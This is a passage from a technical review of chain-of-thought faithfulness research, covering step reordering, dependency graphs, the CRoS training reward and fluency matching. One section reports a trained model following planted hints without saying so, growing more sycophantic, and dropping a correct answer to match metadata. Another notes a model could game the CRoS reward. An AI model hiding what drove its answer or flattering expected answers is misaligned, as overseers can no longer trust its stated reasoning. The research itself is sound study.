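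The index can also show that a graph may be missing dependencies. A single dependency rules out half of all orders, so the index is at most 0.5 unless the graph has no dependencies. On RuleTaker, a set of logic problems, He and colleagues report an index between 0.9 and 1 for 44% of their solutions. The model that extracted the dependencies must therefore have found none in those solutions. Some may have only one step or consist of independent steps, but the model may also have missed dependencies.

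### Matching the amount of disorder

A dependency-breaking order often differs more from the original than a dependency-respecting one does. To compare them fairly, a researcher needs a measure of disorder. Kendall's τ compares every pair of steps:

τ = (C − D) / (t(t − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs still in their original order, D is the number in reversed order, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. The original order has τ = 1, a complete reversal has τ = −1, and random orders average 0.

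Five steps form ten pairs. The order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 reverses three of them (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 3 and 4), so C = 7, D = 3 and τ = 0.4. The order 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 also reverses three pairs (1 and 4, 2 and 4, 3 and 4), so it has the same τ. But it puts the discounted price of the pads (step 4) before their full price (step 2), which step 4 depends on.

| Order | Respects the graph? | Reversed pairs | τ | τ without step 5 |
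|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | Yes | 2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 | Yes | 3 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | No | 3 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

The last two rows make a good test pair because both orders are equally far from the original by this measure, and both end with the discounted pens and the total. If a model answers correctly after the first order and wrongly after the second, the broken dependency is the most likely cause, since the amount of disorder and the last figure before the total are the same in both.

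The match isn't perfect, however. The first order finishes with the pads before it turns to the pens, while the second switches back and forth, which may make it harder to follow. On the other hand, the second keeps steps 1, 2 and 3 together in their original order, while the first separates all the steps that were originally adjacent. A second pair, 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 and 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, helps to rule out switching as the cause of any difference in the model's performance. Both orders have τ = 0.6 and the same two final steps, and only 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 breaks the dependency of step 4 on step 2. In this pair, the order that respects the dependency switches more often between pens and pads. If the model does worse after the dependency-breaking order in both pairs, switching is unlikely to be the cause. Longer chains offer more orders to choose from, and repeating the comparison over many chains makes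 it less likely that incidental differences between orders explain the result.

Many experimenters shuffle the steps at random, and some reject shuffles that are too close to the original order. The CRoS score, for example, uses a cutoff of τ ≤ 0.3. In the shopping problem, 91 of the 120 orders meet this cutoff. All 91 break at least one dependency, because the six orders that respect the dependencies have a τ of 0.4 or higher. In 82 of the 91, the total is also no longer at the end. If the answer changes after such a shuffle, the cause could be the broken dependencies, the general disorder or the new position of the total.

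A low τ doesn't always mean broken dependencies. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, the first ten on one question and the last ten on an unrelated one. Swapping the two halves breaks no dependencies but gives τ = −0.05. In another 20-step chain, swapping two neighbouring steps breaks a dependency if the second uses the first's result, yet τ is still 0.99. A researcher studying dependencies therefore has to check each order against the graph.

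### Finding the graph of a real chain

Synthetic problems are the easiest source of graphs, because the program that generates a problem can also record its proof. The logic problem sets ProntoQA and ProofWriter come with such proofs. But a model may skip a proof step, add one or restate a premise, so the researcher still has to match the proof to the chain.

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) shows how much this matching matters. Nakamura tested whether GPT-4o's steps responded to changes in the premises of 50 ProntoQA problems. An early version of the study matched steps by number, pairing the third step of the chain with the third step of the proof, while the corrected version matched them by conclusion. The share of correctly solved problems with at least one step that did not respond to a premise it should have used rose from 28% to 66%, though Nakamura had also corrected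 an error in the altered premises. Even in the corrected version, 17 chain steps had no counterpart in the proofs, and 9 proof steps had none in the chains.

A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written as code, can show exactly which earlier results each line of a formal proof uses. But the formal proof may divide the argument quite differently from the model's own text, so its dependencies may not match those between the model's steps.

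For ordinary chains, most researchers ask a language model to list the earlier steps that each step uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. On chains for MATH problems, GPT-4o found 90% of the links between steps in the reference graphs, and 69% of the links it listed were correct. On the easier GSM8K, the figures were 94% and 86%. The reference graphs also came from a model, OpenAI's o1-preview, but two of the researchers disagreed with it in only 4 of the 71 cases they checked.

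Missing links are the more dangerous error when the goal is to produce orders that respect dependencies. If the annotating model misses the link from step 2 to step 4 in the shopping problem, the number of apparently valid orders rises from 6 to 15. One of them is 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, which puts step 4 before step 2, so a researcher who used it would be treating an order that breaks a dependency as one that respects them all. If a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each link, it has a 66% chance of finding all four in this graph, but only a 4% chance of finding every link in a chain with 30.

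A false extra link instead rules out usable orders. If the model adds a link from step 3 to step 4, only three orders remain, and 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 is no longer among them. The researcher may then wrongly classify that order as breaking a dependency.

Some extra links are harmless, though, because an indirect link doesn't rule out any order that the direct links allow. Mukherjee and colleagues also asked models about each pair of steps separately. On correct GSM8K solutions, this raised the share of links that GPT-4o found from 94% to 99%, but lowered the share of its links that were correct from 89% to 75%, partly because it often listed indirect dependencies, such as one from step 1 to step 5. The 75% may therefore understate how well pairwise questions suit reordering. However, they require many more calls to the model, since a chain of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs.

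*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the model to rate its confidence in each link from 0 to 1 and to leave out links below 0.3. A dependency-respecting order should obey every listed link, including those with low ratings, while a dependency-breaking order should violate at least one link with a high rating. This reduces both kinds of misclassification, provided the ratings are reliable, which people can check by reading a sample.

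A program can check that the graph is well formed. The rules in *DAG-Math* (2025) require every listed dependency to be an existing, earlier step, and the number of steps to match the input. These rules also prevent loops, which would make a valid order impossible. The program can't detect an incorrect link that follows the rules.

People can agree well about links. Lee and colleagues had pairs of annotators independently mark the links in 31 chains, and their agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model they tried scored only 0.65 against these human graphs (an F1 score, which combines the share of human-marked links the model found with the share of its listed links that were correct). A link counted as correct only if the model also named the right one of 14 kinds, so the model may have been better at detecting links than this score suggests. When people edited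 a model's graphs, the original output scored 0.87 against the edited version. That score is probably too high, since editors tend to leave plausible links alone.

Several of these 14 kinds matter for reordering even though they are not dependencies in the sense used here. One connects a statement with the step that contradicts or corrects it, and another connects a plan with the step that carries it out. A graph of only inferences would allow the correction "Wait, 10% off £20 is £18" to come before the error, because the £18 follows from the £20 and not from the £16. The sorting program should therefore treat these links as ordering constraints too.

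Even a perfect graph of this kind describes the text, and the model may use it differently. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) estimated how much earlier steps help predict each later step and the answer. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 18% of this predictive information on MATH came from steps that the graph did not list as necessary. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the share was 26%.

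*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures links inside the model instead. It blocks later tokens from attending directly to one sentence and records how much the predictions for later sentences change. Lee and colleagues found that causal links measured inside a model did not match the structure they had read from the text. So if reordering breaks a dependency but leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't show the dependency graph was wrong. The model may have attended to the result it needed but not to the step that justified it.

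### The step that states the answer

In 96 of the 120 possible orders of the shopping problem's steps, the total is no longer last, and its position may affect the answer more than the order of the reasoning does. Keeping the total last avoids this problem but gives the model the answer. When the model is forced to answer, it is better to delete the total (step 5), as in the paraphrase test, and reorder the other four steps.

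Deleting a step changes τ, as the last column of the table shows. The test pair becomes 2, 4, 1, 3 and 4, 1, 2, 3, and both orders have τ = 0. The first still satisfies the dependencies and would now pass the cutoff of 0.3. A researcher who reports τ therefore has to say whether it includes the answer step.

Long chains need more care because later steps can refer back to the answer. If the researcher deletes every statement of the answer, a later check such as "70 is correct because both bases work" depends on a statement that is no longer there, so the researcher must delete the check too. Masking the answer instead keeps every step and the links between them.

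The last remaining step can also give one order an advantage. If the researcher cuts the chain about number bases just before its answer, the original order ends with the two bases the model must add, while a shuffle may put them near the top. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the same last step in every order, including the original. In the shopping problem, the original order would then have to become 1, 2, 4, 3. This swaps two independent steps so that the chain ends on the discounted pens, as the test pair does.

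## What reordering experiments have found

Large models can often read the right answer from a chain of thought even after a program has shuffled its lines. But training a model on shuffled chains can eliminate all the gains it would have made from the same chains in their original order. These results are compatible because a model needs the earlier steps while writing a chain, but can see all the results when reading a finished one. Most of the reading experiments also leave the answer in the text, which makes order seem less important than it is.

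### Shuffling lines, words and tokens

Chen and colleagues shuffled chains of thought at several levels, gave them back to the models, and forced the models to answer each time. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Model | Original | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled within lines | All words shuffled | All tokens shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | OLMo | 78.00 | 78.00 | 72.00 | 77.67 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
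| | GPT-OSS | 91.33 | 90.94 | 90.60 | 62.21 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| | DeepSeek | 88.67 | 89.67 | 90.33 | 89.67 | 16.33 | 0.00 |
| CodeElo (programming) | OLMo | 55.91 | 46.31 | 3.94 | 0.25 | 12.81 | 7.64 |
| | GPT-OSS | 50.25 | 43.38 | 36.03 | 31.06 | 27.45 | 21.81 |
| | DeepSeek | 63.48 | 61.03 | 65.69 | 27.21 | 20.83 | 0.00 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | OLMo | 58.08 | 55.56 | 54.55 | 47.98 | 26.77 | 35.86 |
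| | GPT-OSS | 71.21 | 71.21 | 69.70 | 55.56 | 44.44 | 44.44 |
| | DeepSeek | 78.79 | 78.79 | 78.79 | 69.70 | 56.06 | 46.97 |

Shuffling the lines lowered AIME scores by at most 0.4 points. The researchers' own figures show larger losses elsewhere, although they claim a loss of less than 0.5 points across all models and tasks. On CodeElo, OLMo fell from 55.91% to 46.31% and GPT-OSS from 50.25% to 43.38%, losing about 20% and 24%, respectively, of what the chain had contributed. OLMo's drop is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS's drop is about twice its standard error and is probably real. The losses of about 2.5 points for DeepSeek on CodeElo and OLMo on GPQA-Diamond are too small to distinguish from noise.

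The results probably differ because the two benchmarks require different kinds of answers. An AIME answer is a single number that fits on one line, while a CodeElo answer is a whole program, and the chain may contain a draft of it. Shuffling the lines of that draft changes what the program does. A researcher could test this explanation by shuffling only the prose lines.

Shuffling the words within each line hurt OLMo far more on CodeElo, where it scored 3.94%, lower than with no chain of thought. DeepSeek's score did not drop, so the scrambled text evidently still contained enough information to write the program, but OLMo couldn't use it.

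On AIME, OLMo and DeepSeek did surprisingly well with shuffled words, answering about as accurately as they did from the original chain. But a "word" in a mathematical chain can be a whole calculation. The printed chain about number bases, for example, contains "21+49" and "21+7=28;" without spaces. If the program split the text at spaces, as seems likely, the word shuffle left these calculations intact, and only the token shuffle broke them up. The researchers conclude that words are the smallest units a model needs, but the AIME results may partly be due to the models writing formulas without spaces.

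In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 two facts from which to answer a science question and shuffled the words within each fact. Accuracy hardly changed. When asked to restore the word order, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, so the models were not answering by first repairing the sentences. Deleting the keywords of the answer from the facts lowered accuracy by 14 to 34 points. The models could apparently find the answer by matching words, without working out what the facts meant.

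Chen and colleagues also tested OLMo's base model, which has had no training in reasoning or following instructions. On AIME, it scored 78.33% with the original chains and 78.67% with shuffled lines, almost exactly like the finished model. They infer that tolerance of reordering comes from pretraining. The two models differed more on code, where shuffling the lines lowered the base model's score by 15 points and the finished model's by 10. The base model is also very unlikely to have solved the competition problems itself, since it scores zero without a chain. Its 78% mainly shows that picking the answer out of a finished chain takes little work.

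### Hiding the answer and the words around it

To find out what information the models were getting from the chains of thought, Chen and colleagues masked parts of GPT-OSS's chains on AIME problems, with and without shuffling the lines. In some runs, they also left out the question.

| What GPT-OSS could not see | Original order | Lines shuffled | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing hidden) | 91.3% | 90.9% | −0.4 |
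| The answer | 73.3% | 71.3% | −2.0 |
| The prose (all letters) | 96.0% | 90.6% | −5.4 |
| The prose and the answer | 68.1% | 51.8% | −16.3 |
| The question | 89.3% | 91.3% | +2.0 |
| The question and the answer | 63.7% | 65.7% | +2.0 |
| The question and the prose | 92.8% | 54.0% | −38.8 |
| The question, the prose and the answer | 18.8% | 3.6% | −15.2 |

The second row is the best evidence that copying alone doesn't explain the tolerance of shuffling. With the answer hidden, shuffling lowered the score by only 2 points, but this estimate is imprecise. Even if all 300 chains were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, and they are not, because each of the 30 problems has ten chains.

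The printed chain also shows that this condition may require little reasoning. One line reads "Thus the required sum is 21+49 = 70." Even with the answer masked, the line gives the two numbers to add and identifies their sum as the answer, so the model can use it wherever the shuffle puts it.

Masking the letters removes the words "required sum". The calculation 21+49 remains among many others, but nothing in its line marks it as the one that matters. In the original order, its position is still a clue, because the result usually appears near the end of a chain. Shuffling removes that clue too, which would explain why shuffling a masked chain lowers the score by 16 points.

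Shuffling the lines lowers accuracy most when the model can see neither the question nor the prose. GPT-OSS then scored 92.8% with the lines in order and 54.0% with them shuffled, although the answer was in the text both times. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it matters which symbols are present but not where they appear. The question, the prose and the order each help the model identify the answer, and any of them can make up for the loss of another. An ordinary shuffle leaves the question and the prose in place, so it can show that the model did not need the order, but not that the model does not use it.

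In a final set of runs, the researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the chain stated the true answer. With the lines in order, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed at 91.3%. With the lines shuffled, it fell from 90.9% to 86.3%. The researchers attribute the model's resistance to the numerical relations in the chain, which rule out false answers. A simpler explanation is that no calculation in the chain leads to 123, so the sentence looks out of place. The decline after shuffling could be chance, but we would also expect it if the order helped the model distinguish the conclusion from the inserted sentences.

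### Small models and the last number

In much smaller models, shuffling seems to do harm more by moving the answer from its usual place than by breaking the dependencies between steps. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school word problems. Shuffling the steps preserved between 68% and 87% of what the chain contributed. Keeping the step with the answer at the end and shuffling only the others recovered 99% of the loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% for Llama-3.2-1B.

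When Liu added a wrong number after the answer step, Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time. They copied it much less often when it stood alone or followed the word "Note", so the copying depended on the number being presented as the answer, not just on its coming last.

In another test, Liu kept the intermediate results correct and changed only the final answer in the chain to a wrong one. Qwen answered correctly 8% of the time, compared with 40% when Liu cut the chain off before the answer. In the shopping problem, such a model would be given £3 and £18, followed by "The total is £25", and would answer £25, although it could sometimes have added the two prices itself if the total had been left out.

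If a model relies on copying numbers from its chain of thought, shuffling the steps should hurt its performance more when there is no number to copy. On logic puzzles whose answer is a letter, shuffled chains kept only 44% of their contribution for Qwen and 21% for Llama. This fits the copying explanation but doesn't prove it, because the puzzles also differ from arithmetic in other ways.

Larger models copy more selectively. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied the false number about 10% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so between 5% and 32% of the time. Liu's explanation therefore doesn't directly apply to GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion parameters and still answered most AIME problems with the answer masked. But it does mean that a reordering test on a small model is nearly worthless unless the researcher controls where the answer appears.

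### CRoS, a reward for sensitivity to order

The researchers behind *CRoS* turned shuffling into a training signal. They start from the idea that a chain which really leads to its answer should support that answer less well when its steps are out of order. For a response r with chain s, the score is

F(r) = ℓ(s) − (1/M) × [ ℓ(s̃₁) + … + ℓ(s̃_M) ]

Here ℓ is the mean log-probability per token of the response's own final answer, given the question and a chain, and s̃₁ to s̃_M are shuffled versions of s. The researchers use two shuffles (M = 2), each with a Kendall's τ of at most 0.3, and skip chains with fewer than four steps.

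Suppose the answer "£21" is a single token with a probability of 0.96 after the original chain, and 0.80 and 0.60 after the two shuffled chains. Then F = ln 0.96 − (ln 0.80 + ln 0.60)/2 = 0.33. If the order made no difference, F would be 0.

A frozen copy of the model from before training calculates these probabilities. During training, the model writes eight responses to each question, and the program ranks only the correct ones by F. The highest-ranked response gets a bonus of 0.3 on top of the reward for a correct answer, and the lowest-ranked loses 0.3.

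The researchers prefer shuffling steps to deleting them or inserting errors, because these older methods change the information in the chain. They show that such methods can also backfire when used as rewards. When models were rewarded if cutting their chain changed the answer, they learned to write chains of about 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 for models rewarded only for correct answers. A model with so little reasoning to go on has to guess, and its guess changes easily. With CRoS, the models did not shorten their chains this way, and the average was 1,762 tokens.

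A line can lose or change its meaning when it moves, which undermines the central premise that shuffling leaves the content alone. The paper's abstract describes a change of order "without altering content", but its description of the method is rightly more cautious. A model could therefore raise its score by writing lines that make no sense alone, without depending on its reasoning any more than before. It could also raise its score by stating its answer only once, at the end, because nearly every shuffle would then move the answer. The frozen model has 4 billion parameters, and Liu's results suggest that models of about that size are quite sensitive to the answer's position.

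To support the premise, the researchers inserted a sentence that gives away the answer at different points in a chain. CRoS scores stayed between 0.07 and 0.12, while scores from the deletion method ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and those from the error method from 0.36 to 0.54. These results support the premise less than they appear to, because the scores are on different scales. The highest CRoS score was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the error method. Some of the stability in CRoS scores also comes from the method itself, since the shuffle moves the revealing sentence to a random place wherever it started. The test also doesn't address whether shuffling damages the meaning of the other lines.

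A low F score also does not show that the chain played no part in the answer. On AIME, OLMo scored 78% with its chain, 78% with the lines shuffled and 0% without the chain, so its answers depended entirely on the chain but hardly at all on the order of the lines. F measures reliance on order, which is only one way of relying on a chain, and it does so in the frozen model rather than the one that training has changed.

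### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. The model trained with CRoS solved 46.8% of 500 problems, compared with 43.8% for the best rival causal reward and 41.8% for a reward based only on correct answers. The margin of error on the 3-point lead is about 6 points. In a repeat test with 2,500 problems, CRoS scored 44.9% and the correct-answer reward 43.6%. CRoS also came first at the standard difficulty with a larger model and with other training puzzles, in one case by only 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real but small.

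CRoS training had a larger effect on how often the model acknowledged hints. The researchers added a false hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, to questions the model had answered correctly. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time after CRoS training, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. No other trained model exceeded 20.2%. Under a stricter rule that the chain must name the hint's source, the rate was 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the next best model.

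One example shows both the benefit and the drawback. The CRoS model is asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and correctly calculates 0.234375. It then writes that the metadata gives 0.24609375 and that it should recalculate "to match the expected answer", and it adopts the wrong figure. A person monitoring the model would see from its reasoning why it changed its answer.

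The model also gave in more often. Its sycophancy score, averaged over the four kinds of hint, was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after training with the plain reward and 0.106 before any training. If this score is the share of questions on which the model adopts the hint, we can estimate how often it does so without saying so:

| Model | Follows the hint | Acknowledges it when following | Follows it silently |
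|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.6% | 20.2% | about 8.5% |
| Plain reward | 13.9% | 18.8% | about 11.3% |
| CRoS | 21.8% | 34.0% | about 14.4% |

The last column is rough because it multiplies averages, but it suggests that CRoS training made the model more likely overall to follow a hint without mentioning it, even though the model mentioned the hint more often in the cases where it followed one. The model also declined fewer unanswerable questions. The researchers suggest that a model which depends more on its chain is more easily affected by whatever gets into it.

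### Learning from chains in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues hope that models could one day generate reasoning steps in parallel, since models can read the steps in any order. They acknowledge that they tested only how the model reads the steps. The model still wrote each line with access to the earlier ones, and shuffling the lines afterwards doesn't change that.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how training on disordered chains affects a model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 chains written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers, and, for comparison, on damaged versions of the same chains. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

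| Training chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% |
| Original chains | 66.3% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1% |

Shuffling all the steps removed the entire benefit of training, even though the worked solution after each chain was still correct and in order. The average weights a set of 30 problems the same as a set of 500, but the pattern is the same on the larger set, where the model scored 89.2% after training on the original chains and 81.8% after training on the shuffled ones.

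The model's own chains suggest why. After training on fully shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made. It had learned to write steps that sounded right, but in an order where the results they depended on were missing.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the chains matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The original subtitle was "Structure, not content, is what matters!", but the published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, dropped it. The subtitle was too strong, because replacing every digit did far more damage than any change of order. Qwen's tolerance of partly wrong digits is also less surprising than it seems, because it could already do arithmetic and random errors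 don't teach it any particular wrong result.

He and colleagues separated harmless reordering from harmful reordering. They trained three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions to logic problems, then added copies of the solutions with the steps reordered. Some models got copies in which each step still came after the steps it depended on, and others got randomly shuffled copies. The three models, three problem sets and two versions of each test make 18 comparisons.

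Copies that respected the dependencies raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points over training without copies. Randomly shuffled copies did worse in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but still raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. About a quarter of the 2.6-point gain may therefore come from having more examples, which makes the remaining 1.9 points a better estimate of the benefit of respecting the dependencies. The gap between the two kinds of copies was largest on FOLIO, at 3.1 points, where half of the solutions allowed less than a tenth of all possible orders. It was just over 1 point on the two datasets whose solutions could be reordered more freely.

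Random shuffling did much less harm here than in the study by Li and colleagues, probably because the models were also trained on the original solutions. An occasional shuffled example alongside an ordered one does only slight harm, but a model trained on nothing but shuffled examples learns to write its own steps out of order.

Diffusion language models fill in positions throughout a text over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests such a model by making it put its answer before its reasoning, and finds that the answer can come first in the text provided that the model doesn't settle on it first. On problems with bracketed multiplication, the model didn't settle on the answer until it had found the numbers it needed, and its accuracy kept rising, from about 25% to about 35%. On simple addition and subtraction, where the answer was about as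 easy to fill in as the numbers, the model settled on the answer too early, and accuracy stayed at about 55%.

### The order of facts in the question

Other studies reorder the facts in the question and let the model write its own chain of thought. The model then has to find the right fact for each step and derive every intermediate result itself, whereas a shuffled chain already contains those results. These studies therefore don't test whether models need their reasoning steps in order, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that models do.

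The best-known study is *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Chi and colleagues gave models from 2023 and early 2024 a set of if-then rules and asked for a proof. With 12 rules in the order the proof uses them, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 84.5% in other orders. PaLM 2-L's success rate fell from 88% to 57.5% when the rules were in reverse order. The models tended to apply the rules in the order given, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented a fact to make it apply.

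The same researchers reordered school word problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop is larger than a typical reordering would cause, because they had searched for orders that made a model fail.

Newer models are much less sensitive to reordering. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, so phrasing affected these models much more than the order of the facts did.

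That study also shows that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. When the researchers added irrelevant statements to the questions, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of them and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy barely changed. Yi-Chang Chen and colleagues report only accuracy for their shuffled chains. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek each scored exactly the same on GPQA-Diamond before and after the lines were shuffled, but individual answers may still have changed. The same-answer rate would show whether they did.

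A model may register the order of the text even when reordering doesn't change its answer. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines 16 models on problems where the order of the rules doesn't affect the answer. The models that solved more of these problems also distinguished the orders more clearly in their internal activations. Models may therefore do well on reordered text by tracking the order and compensating for it rather than by ignoring it.

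### How the findings fit together

The effect of reordering depends on how much work the model has left to do after reading the reordered text. After a complete chain for an AIME problem, the model only has to find one number or finish one sum, so order hardly matters as long as words identify the right line. On CodeElo, it has to assemble a program from lines whose meaning depends on their sequence, and two of the three models lost accuracy. In training, the order of steps in the examples shapes how the model writes every later chain, and training on fully shuffled steps worked no better than not training at all.

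CRoS fits this pattern too. It measures small changes in probability that may not change the answer, and it uses a small model, which is more likely to be disrupted when the conclusion is moved. Its scores can therefore distinguish between chains even if shuffling would rarely change a large model's answer.

A chain of thought may still record how the model reached its result even if shuffling the steps doesn't lower accuracy, since the model may have needed the original order while writing. A drop in accuracy after shuffling doesn't prove that the model followed the argument step by step, because a displaced answer or a line that makes no sense in its new place can also lower accuracy.

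Two experiments would be more informative than another random shuffle. The first would hide the answer and compare orders that respect the dependencies with equally disordered ones that break them, such as 2, 4, 1, 3 with 4, 1, 2, 3 in the shopping problem. A study by He and colleagues made a similar comparison for training, but did not match the amount of disorder, and neither Yi-Chang Chen's group nor *CRoS* made the comparison for models reading a chain. The second experiment would reorder only the first half of a chain and let the model continue. The model would then have to build on the disordered steps instead of reading off a result, so a loss of accuracy would be much better evidence that it reasons from its steps in sequence.

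## Separating wording and order from fluency and the rewriter's influence

Suppose a model solves the shopping problem with its own chain of thought but fails with a paraphrase that two people have checked. The rewording made a difference, but the model may not have depended on the specific words it lost. It may do worse with text it wouldn't have written, or the rewriter's own habits may have affected the result. Reordered chains share the first problem, since a model seldom writes its steps in a shuffled order.

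### How unfamiliar text can change an answer

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all five sets of answers. Every model was most certain about the next token when it was reading its own. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. The gap between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion.

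Surprise seems to be part of the cause. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. In Llama-3.1-70B, a token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about the next token. Uncertainty also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with high surprise, without changing the text.

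A rewriter's unusual phrasing could therefore make a model less certain in its later steps, and a model that samples from flatter probabilities will make more mistakes. G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty but not accuracy, and used fairly simple prompts, so it is unknown how many more mistakes a model would make on a hard problem.

A smooth paraphrase could instead make the model more certain of its answer. Even a base model became more certain as it read a run of predictable tokens that it had sampled at low temperature. Suppose losing the original wording lowers the probability of "£21" from 0.96 to 0.90, but the smoother text raises it to 0.95. The researcher would see almost no effect and conclude that wording doesn't matter. Smooth text can also make a wrong answer more probable, because greater certainty favours whichever answer the model already prefers.

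### Measuring fluency

The usual measure of fluency is the mean log-probability of the chain's tokens under the tested model. For a question q and a chain r with tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

L(r) = (1/T) × [ ln p(x₁ | q) + ln p(x₂ | q, x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | q, x₁, …, x_T₋₁) ]

The researcher runs the question and the chain through the model once, without generating any text, and reads the probabilities. The chain has to be in the same place as in the test, because a model assigns different probabilities to the same text in its own turn and in a user's message. Many papers instead report perplexity, e^(−L), which is lower for more fluent text.

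*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses such a filter, keeping a corrupted step only if it changed the token count by at most two and its perplexity was at most 1.5 times the original's on school mathematics, or 3.5 times on logic and bracket-matching tasks. Those perplexity limits allow average surprisal to rise by 0.41 and 1.25 nats per token, respectively. The paraphrases used as a control had no such limit, so they could be much less natural than the corrupted steps they were supposed to match. Both should have the same upper limit, along with a lower limit to exclude text that is too smooth.

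Averaging over a whole chain hides individual unlikely tokens. In a chain of 200 tokens, a single token with 10 extra nats of surprise raises the perplexity by only 5%. Such tokens are easier to detect if the reworded steps are measured separately, as well as the first few tokens after each place where the program has joined two pieces of text.

A model that samples at temperature 1 regularly picks words other than the most probable one, so its own chains contain some surprise, and the most fluent paraphrase isn't necessarily the best match for them. Suppose the model has written "The pens" and gives the next word these probabilities.

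| Next word | Probability | Surprise S | S − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| are | 0.3 | 1.20 | +0.31 |
| come | 0.1 | 2.30 | +1.40 |

The entropy H here is 0.90, the average surprise when the model picks the word itself. The last column therefore averages zero when weighted by the probabilities. G. and Lindsey used this excess surprise, divided by H, to study single tokens. A researcher can average S − H over a whole chain. A result near zero means the text is about as surprising to the model as its own writing would be, while a positive result means it is more surprising and a negative one means it is less. At lower temperatures, the model's own chains score below zero, so the baseline should be the score of the unedited chains.

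### What matching on fluency leaves behind

To match on fluency, a researcher can produce, say, ten paraphrases of each chain, keep the one whose fluency score is closest to the original's, and choose the content edits the same way. Overall fluency is then unlikely to explain much of any difference between the results for paraphrases and content edits, but style still could.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) provides one sign of this. The model's own texts had much lower perplexity than texts by people or by models outside the Llama family, yet perplexity was a poor predictor of which texts the model would say it had written.

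Studies of models as judges provide similar evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes judges' preference for their own answers to a preference for low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. But in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preferences and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was held fixed. Judging an answer isn't the same as continuing a chain of thought, but two texts with the same perplexity can evidently affect a model differently.

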